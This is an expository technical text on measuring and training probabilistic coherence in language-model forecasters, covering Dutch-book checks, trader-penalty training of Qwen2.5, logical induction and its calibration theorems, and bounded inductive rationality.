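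When two probabilities should sum to 100 percent, answers of 50 and 60 percent score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by ten points but score 0.057, because a ten-point difference matters more near 0 or 100 percent.

They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, with and without step-by-step reasoning. On more than half of the questions, o1-mini failed the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violation and their squared loss once the outcomes were known.

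| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "Both A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both A and B. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes the check on opposites but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. That may be why the conditional check was more informative. The correlations compare a small number of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

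One experiment tested whether improving consistency would improve accuracy, using a forecaster that generates related questions, collects a model's answers and adjusts them until they agree. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks it used, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately. The theorem about squared loss allows this result because it guarantees an improvement only in the total over all the related questions. The forecaster reports just one of the adjusted answers, which may get worse.

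These results support using coherence as a rough way to compare models on questions that won't resolve for years. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, measured it on stock returns up to ten years ahead. But the correlation comes from models that nobody had optimized for coherence, and it could disappear once developers optimize for it.

### The cost of a complete check

Fourteen questions about one day's return involve only four cases, so the linear program is tiny. Questions about four days' returns involve 256 cases. If $n$ statements can be true or false in any combination, they involve $2^n$ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 statements.

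Dragonevskiy cites a proof from 1988 that checking full coherence is NP-complete. The problem is hard because it includes satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. If every logical constraint in a long list is given a probability of 1, the probabilities are coherent exactly when all the constraints can be true together. Proving incoherence with a Dutch book can also be hard, because the list of bets may be short, but confirming that it makes a profit in every possible case can take an enormous search.

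Coherence is much easier to check against bets on only a few statements at a time. A thousand statements contain about 166 million groups of three, and each group has at most eight cases, so a computer can check them all. These checks can miss a contradiction among four statements, just as checks on pairs can miss a contradiction among three. Suppose three candidates compete for one job and each gets a probability of 50 percent. Any two of these forecasts are coherent, because the job might be certain to go to one of those two candidates. But someone who sells the forecaster bets on all three collects 1.50 and pays out at most 1, for a profit of at least 1/6 per unit staked.

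Dragonevskiy concludes that a forecaster with limited compute can be coherent only up to some level. This is certainly true of what anyone can verify, since a particular forecaster may happen to be fully coherent. Incomplete checks are still safe to use, because a profit found on three statements remains a profit however many others there are. (Logical induction, the subject of the next section, limits the bettor's computing time instead of the number of statements.)

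### Log loss on authors who disagree

Some incoherence in language models may be unrelated to limited compute. Dragonevskiy considers a training corpus written in equal parts by two authors, each perfectly consistent. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first writes formally a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the time and casually otherwise, and the second does the reverse.

A model that states the true conditional probabilities achieves the lowest possible log loss. With $\rho=0.6$, it gives the claim a probability of 80 percent after a formal opening and 20 percent after a casual one. A trader can then buy a bet on the claim for 0.20 in casual language and sell the same bet for 0.80 in formal language. The payoffs cancel whether the claim is true or false, so the trader keeps the difference of 0.60, which equals $\rho$. A larger model or more text of the same kind won't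 close this gap, because the model already has the lowest possible log loss.

In this corpus, style is evidence about who is writing and hence about what comes next, so one could object that the model has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts the premise but argues that a user's choice of wording isn't a sample from the corpus. Asking a question in casual instead of formal English provides no evidence about whether the claim is true, yet it changes the probability the model gives.

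Both sides seem right, because they are considering different events. As forecasts of how a text continues, 80 and 20 percent are perfectly calibrated. They are incoherent only as forecasts of whether the claim is true, which is how most users would read them. So the theorem describes a mismatch between what the training objective measures and what users want. Changing the corpus could also close this gap, contrary to Dragonevskiy's claim that only a new term in the objective can. The profit equals $\rho$, so it would disappear if both authors wrote equally often in both styles, for instance because the developer had added paraphrases.

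The theorem also can't explain all of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found. The theorem's ideal model is coherent as long as the context stays the same, and their basic experiment used the same context for all 14 questions about a stock.

### Training against a trader

Before training models against a trader, Dragonevskiy measured the trader's profits on four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using questions about capitals, ages and the heights of mountains. Within a single question format, the median profit was below 0.03 for every model, under the 0.05 threshold he had set in advance for abandoning the project. He found larger profits when he later compared formats. A trader who bet on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format made between 0.02 and 0.15 per unit staked on average.

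He therefore trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with log loss on factual questions and a penalty equal to a trader's profit. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats. Median profit on negations fell from 0.331 without the penalty to 0.003 with it, but half of the runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed models gave every claim a probability of 50 percent. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. The trader earns nothing in either case, so the penalty doesn't discourage such answers.

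The second experiment added a calibration term, a squared loss on claims whose truth was known. With this term, only one of ten runs clearly deteriorated. Dragonevskiy later removed the trader to measure the effect of the calibration term alone.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Log loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
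| With calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With calibration term and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term more than halved the profit on negations but did not improve consistency across formats, so that improvement came from the trader. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85 percent with both terms and 83 percent with log loss alone, so the extra coherence did not reduce accuracy. Training on log loss alone had made the model less coherent.

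Coherence also spread to some bets the trader had never made. In all ten runs, training lowered the profit on transitive comparisons, such as three claims about which of three mountains is higher. The trader also doesn't need a list of valid bets. In another experiment, a small network was given four genuine Dutch books and four decoys, all unlabeled, and it learned to put 75 percent of its budget on the genuine ones.

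Results were less stable at a larger scale. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, although none of four exploratory runs with adjusted settings did. A low profit can also be misleading. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent within each format, largely because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 100 percent. Such answers are coherent as long as they don't contradict each other, no matter how many are wrong.

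These experiments measured coherence and accuracy, so they don't establish that the trained models were well calibrated. Kato shows that replacing a model's answers with the nearest coherent ones lowers its total squared loss and reduces every label-free certificate to zero, but can raise the calibration error of the separate questions. Once a developer has trained a model to be coherent, a coherence check is no longer independent evidence about its calibration. To check calibration, the developer needs outcomes that weren't used in training.

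## Logical induction and its calibration theorems

A forecaster that hasn't finished its calculations can't be expected to be fully coherent. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the example of the $10^{100}$th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10 percent, although the digit isn't random and a long enough calculation would reveal it. A coherent forecaster can't do this, because it must consider a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the forecaster must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

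De Finetti's betting argument has the same problem, because anyone who has calculated the digit can make a guaranteed profit by betting against a forecaster who hasn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement. Its forecaster may lose money, as long as no bettor with limited computing time can win without limit while risking a limited amount. Several theorems about calibration follow from this condition.

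### Prices, traders and exploitation

On each day $n$, the forecaster publishes a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\phi$ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in $\phi$ pays one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, and the forecaster must buy or sell shares at its own prices.

A second program, the deductive process, outputs a growing list of proven sentences. For example, on day $n$ it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

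A trader is a betting strategy that writes an order for each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying at 49.999 cents to selling at 50. A trader is efficient if it writes the order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

Many of a trader's bets will be unsettled on any given day, so the definition values its holdings in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if everything proven by then is true in it and it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If $W(\cdot)$ is the value of a portfolio in world $W$, and $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$ including the cash paid or received, the trader exploits the prices when the set

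$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\ \text{plausible on day } n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of price lists that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share every day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at a dollar, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its possible losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the prices.

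The sentences a trader bets on don't need to have proofs. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 and holds shares worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A possible gain also counts, even if it never becomes certain. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price falls toward 0. A trader can buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but its wealth grows without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. The price of such a sentence therefore can't converge to 0, and by a similar argument it can't converge to 1.

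If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying at 40 and selling at 60, without ever holding more than one share, so every price must converge. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices are coherent.

### Building a logical inductor

It isn't obvious that any computable forecaster can withstand every efficient trader at once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can by describing an algorithm, which does the following on day $n$:

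1. Take the first $n$ traders from a list that includes every efficient trader. The list pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows, so nobody has to work out which programs are efficient.
2. Give copies of each trader budgets of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on. Each copy scales down the trader's orders where necessary, so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
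3. Multiply the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and add them all up. The sum is itself a trader.
4. Search for prices at which this combined trader would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, and publish them.

Step 4 always succeeds because the orders are continuous. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader buys and lowers the price of each sentence it sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it can't gain in any world. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, but the allowance of $2^{-n}$ lets the algorithm use nearby fractions. With a single sentence, this is the sceptic rule from defensive forecasting, where the forecaster looks for a price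 at which the sceptic stakes nothing.

The allowances add up to less than a dollar, so the combined trader never gains a dollar in total. Now suppose trader $k$ always risks less than $b$ dollars, so its copy with that budget places its orders unchanged. After multiplication by their weights, all the other copies together can lose at most two dollars. If $G$ is what trader $k$ has gained since it joined on day $k$, then

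$$2^{-k-b}\,G-2<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G<3\cdot2^{k+b}.$$

Every efficient trader is somewhere on the list, so none of them can gain without limit.

For the 1,000th trader with a budget of one dollar, this cap is about $6\times10^{301}$ dollars. A trader who gains ten cents per bet would never come near it, but one who reinvests could. Suppose the algorithm keeps charging 50 cents for claims that are true 60 percent of the time, and the deductive process settles each claim before the next. If a trader stakes 20 percent of its wealth on each claim, its wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet and reaches the cap after about 35,000 bets, so the mispricing can't last longer than that.

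A program of only 30 bits might be a billion places down a list of all programs, and the cap then allows about 34 billion bets. Weights proportional to $1/k^2$ would also work in the proof and would reduce that number to a few thousand, but the trader would still not join until day one billion. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose their definitions for clarity, not efficiency.

### Four theorems about calibration

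The calibration theorems concern sequences of sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\ldots$ that a program can write down in polynomial time. Every sentence must be provable or refutable from the axioms, but the proofs may be extremely long. Let $p_n$ be the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable.

The simplest case is a sequence in which every sentence is provable. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program on any one input proves it for that input. If the price $p_n$ of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. The price must therefore approach 1, even if running the program on input $n$ takes far longer than $n$ days, so a logical inductor learns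 the pattern without waiting for each calculation.

When some sentences are true and others false, the theorems look at weighted averages of the errors,

$$E_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

The weights $w_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and have an infinite sum. Any efficient rule may set them, and it may depend on the price history as long as the dependence is continuous. In terms of test classes, each such rule is a test, and the same logical inductor is subject to all of them.

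| Theorem | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring calibration | prices fall between $a$ and $b$ infinitely often | if the frequency of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between $a$ and $b$; otherwise it keeps returning arbitrarily close to that range |
| Recurring unbiasedness | any efficient rule for the weights | $E_n$ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0, and if it converges, its limit is 0 |
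| Unbiasedness from feedback | the weighted days are far enough apart to compute each answer before the next | $E_n$ converges to 0 |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | the frequency of true sentences converges to $p$ under every efficient rule for the weights | $p_n$ converges to $p$ |

Recurring calibration is a special case of recurring unbiasedness in which the weights are 1 inside the price range and fade to 0 at its edges. The general theorem is more useful because a forecaster can easily fake plain calibration, for example by pricing some obviously true sentences at 80 cents to offset too many false ones in the same group. The general theorem limits this if an efficient rule can pick out the obvious sentences.

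The last theorem is the only one of the four that determines individual prices. For example, if the claims are that a 7 appears at certain very remote positions in π, and no efficient rule can select positions where 7s make up more or less than 10 percent of the digits, the price of each new claim approaches ten cents. This condition is plausible but unproven. Yuan points out that mathematicians haven't even proved that all ten digits are equally common in π.

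In the proof, a trader buys whenever the price is at least $\varepsilon$ too low, but never holds more than one unsettled share. About a fraction $p$ of its shares pay out, so its settled bets make money on average, and the unsettled ones can cost it at most a dollar. Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the deductive process has settled its old bets, so it may record a settlement late but never before it happens.

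This limit on open bets explains why the second theorem is weaker than the third. If answers arrive slowly, a trader that bets against a bias must either bet rarely or let its possible losses grow without limit, and a trader with unlimited possible losses does not count as exploiting the market. A logical inductor's protection against bias therefore depends on how quickly the deductive process produces answers.

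### Right probabilities, bad calibration

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the best available probabilities look very poor. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a cluster states that the same digit of π is even. The positions of the digits grow so fast from one cluster to the next that no one can compute the digits in time. A forecaster who can't predict the digits should assign every sentence a probability of 50 percent.

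Each cluster contains about 90 percent of all the sentences so far. If the digits alternate between even and odd, 91 percent of the sentences are true after the fifth cluster, 9 percent after the sixth, 91 percent after the seventh, and so on forever. An auditor who checks the record after the sixth cluster finds 111,111 forecasts of 50 percent and an error of 41 percentage points. If the outcomes were independent, the error would almost never exceed half a percentage point by chance. But the record contains only six independent outcomes, so it provides very little evidence about the forecaster.

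The swings also explain the wording of recurring unbiasedness. The frequency of true sentences passes through 50 percent whenever a long cluster of true sentences follows a cluster of false ones, or vice versa, so the average error returns to zero infinitely often without converging to it. The basic theorem about pseudorandom frequencies does not apply either, because it requires the frequency to converge.

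A stronger version of that theorem covers the example. It uses only weights whose sum stays bounded during the time it takes to settle a sentence, such as a weight of 1 on one sentence from each cluster and 0 on the rest. If half the sentences, by weight, are true under every efficient weighting rule of this kind, the prices converge to 50 cents. If the deductive process settled the first sentence of a cluster at once, the prices would change as well as the measurement, because a logical inductor would learn to price the remaining sentences close to $0 or $1.

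### Nothing promised by any particular day

All four theorems describe what happens in the limit. A forecaster could set every price to zero for the first million days and still be a logical inductor if it behaves like one from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any finite number of days, so no finite record can establish whether a forecaster meets the criterion. The cap on traders' gains is a property of the particular algorithm, since the criterion only requires the gains to be finite.

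One might hope for a formula that gives the number of days after which the prices are reliable, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate one for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations. Suppose a program could take any sentence and margin and return a day after which, if the sentence is provable, its price stays within that margin of 1. Someone could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

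1. Look for a proof.
2. Look for a margin and a day later than the program's answer on which the price is further from 1 than the margin.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If it isn't, the trader with the shrinking purchases ensures that its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches always ends, so together they decide whether the sentence is provable, which no program can do for such a theory.

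The cap on gains is consistent with this result. The cap limits how many winning bets a trader can collect on, but the deductive process may take an incalculable time to settle them.

The paper doesn't state a running time for the algorithm either. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out fractions as prices, which the paper doesn't specify. Step 2 checks the possible combinations of truth values for all the sentences a trader has bet on, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially, as in a complete check of coherence. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham notes that the combined trader is computable but not efficiently computable.

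### Why a polynomial-time forecaster can't qualify

A faster algorithm wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no polynomial-time forecaster can keep every polynomial-time trader from exploiting it. The argument combines two devices from *Logical Induction*: sentences about their own prices and a trader that limits its open bets. It assumes that the forecaster is deterministic, that the axioms are strong enough to describe its program, and that the deductive process eventually lists everything the axioms prove.

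1. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below one half". Gödel's technique for self-reference produces such a sentence for every $n$, and a program can write it down quickly.
2. Suppose the forecaster needs at most $n^c$ steps to compute the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$, for some constant $c$. A trader that may use $n^{c+1}$ steps has time to run the forecaster's program and learn the price before writing its order.
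3. If the price is below 50 cents, $\chi_n$ is true and the trader buys a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, $\chi_n$ is false and the trader sells one. In both cases it gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles $\chi_n$, and until then it stands to lose at most 50 cents.
4. The trader places its next bet only after confirming that the deductive process has settled the last one. The axioms prove or refute every $\chi_n$, because running the forecaster's program gives the answer, so the wait always ends.

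The trader can never lose more than 50 cents and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the forecaster. The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only how an order responds to the published price, and this trader's order to buy or sell is fixed by its own advance calculation.

A true logical inductor avoids this problem because efficient traders can't compute its prices in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents, and they must eventually be so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether a price will be above or below it. The polynomial-time forecaster is vulnerable in the same way as the deterministic forecasters in Oakes's proof. Randomizing its prices could help only if the trader can't calculate the random draw.

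The argument shows only that a forecaster can't withstand traders with the same computing budget. If the traders may use at most $n^2$ steps, a forecaster that takes longer may be able to withstand them. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework also works with traders limited in this way and gives weaker inductors with better running times, though they don't calculate those times. So a forecaster with a fixed computing budget can at best withstand traders with smaller budgets.

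### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes the choice of opponents explicit and applies the same approach to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses among several options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The class of hypotheses can be anything, such as all three-layer neural networks or all programs of up to eight megabytes.

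An agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and in those rounds the total shortfall of the rewards from the promises must grow without limit.

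In one of their examples, the agent chooses in round $t$ between the $2^t$th binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a known payment $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Following it always earns the promised amount, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody can predict the digits, this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average when tested, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either.

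As the promises approach 0.5, the agent's estimates must reach the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average, so it has to take the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5. If the payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns an average of 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the digit or always taking the payment.

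The theory also handles options whose rewards depend on the agent's choice. Suppose option A yields 0.5 and option B yields 1 only if the agent's program chooses A, so choosing B always yields 0. A logically omniscient agent runs into a contradiction, since it would know its own choice in advance and then prefer the other option. Under the two conditions, a hypothesis that recommends B and predicts a reward of 1 fails every test because it overestimates the reward by 1. The agent can test it in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on and choose A the rest of the time. After a million rounds, the agent has run seven tests and lost 3.5 of the 500,000 points it would have earned by always choosing A.

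These conditions require less of the estimates than calibration does. An agent that always takes the digit of π and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 satisfies the first condition, although its estimates are useless. The second condition rules out many bad choices but doesn't require the estimates to match the rewards at each value. It also requires the agent to try every tempting recommendation repeatedly, which is safe only if no single trial can do irreversible harm. Plaut and colleagues raise this objection against most regret guarantees.

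Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions, but the conditions still constrain only behavior in the limit. They think no theory can prescribe the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for every problem, or the right odds for a bet on a particular conjecture. An agent that learns to treat remote digits of π as coin flips may start with any odds.

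### Applying the theory to trained networks

Some researchers who study logical induction expect practical systems to come close enough to meeting the criterion that many of its lessons will apply to them, though they grant that online learning theory offers much the same lessons. Sceptics answer that nobody needed an idealized theory of induction to build neural networks. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use, but they hope logical inductors will have the kind of influence that Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor has had. Many practical methods share that predictor's basic approach of combining many experts and rewarding the accurate ones.

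A frozen model doesn't meet the criterion, because a very simple trader can exploit it. Suppose the model assigns 97 percent probability to a sentence that the deductive process has already proved. A trader who buys one share of that sentence every day gains three cents a day forever, because the model never changes its answer. A model that checks the latest list of proofs before answering would avoid this loss, but would still need a way to correct its prices for sentences without proofs.

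The criterion has no measure of closeness, so saying that a model comes close to it doesn't help much. Any billion answers, however bad, could be a logical inductor's first billion. The cap on traders' gains holds at finite times, but it comes from an algorithm that changes its prices every day in response to every trader on its list, and nobody trains or uses a network that way.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, gives another argument for the theory's relevance in the comments on Yuan's post. He is replying to David Corfield, who objects that the paper barely addresses what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, such as an analogy with a theorem in another field. Benson-Tilsen answers that if mathematicians have some procedure for making accurate guesses before they have proofs, then presumably an efficient trader can use it to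 bet. A logical inductor must then eventually be at least as accurate as the procedure.

The same reasoning applies to a language model whose answers a trader can compute in time. But it treats the model as one of the traders, so the guarantee applies only to the logical inductor. The reasoning also answers Corfield only for long sequences of sentences. The algorithm cannot concentrate its effort on one conjecture, and its prices in the meantime have no guarantee.

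The traders are easier to transfer. A trader can exploit a difference between the prices of "A" and "not not A" without determining whether either is true, and a developer can measure its profit after 1,000 questions. Garrabrant and colleagues propose choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, using gradient descent to find prices at which the traders have little left to gain, and testing whether those prices follow logical patterns. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model against a trader in a similar way, and half of the runs without a penalty for inaccurate answers collapsed. In a logical inductor, the deductive process penalizes inaccuracy, because traders profit from every price that a later proof contradicts.

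Such a system might also be hard to inspect. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that their algorithm's probability updates are not very transparent. A price on a given day depends on the orders of every trader so far, and the only explanation available for it is that it left the combined trader almost nothing to gain.
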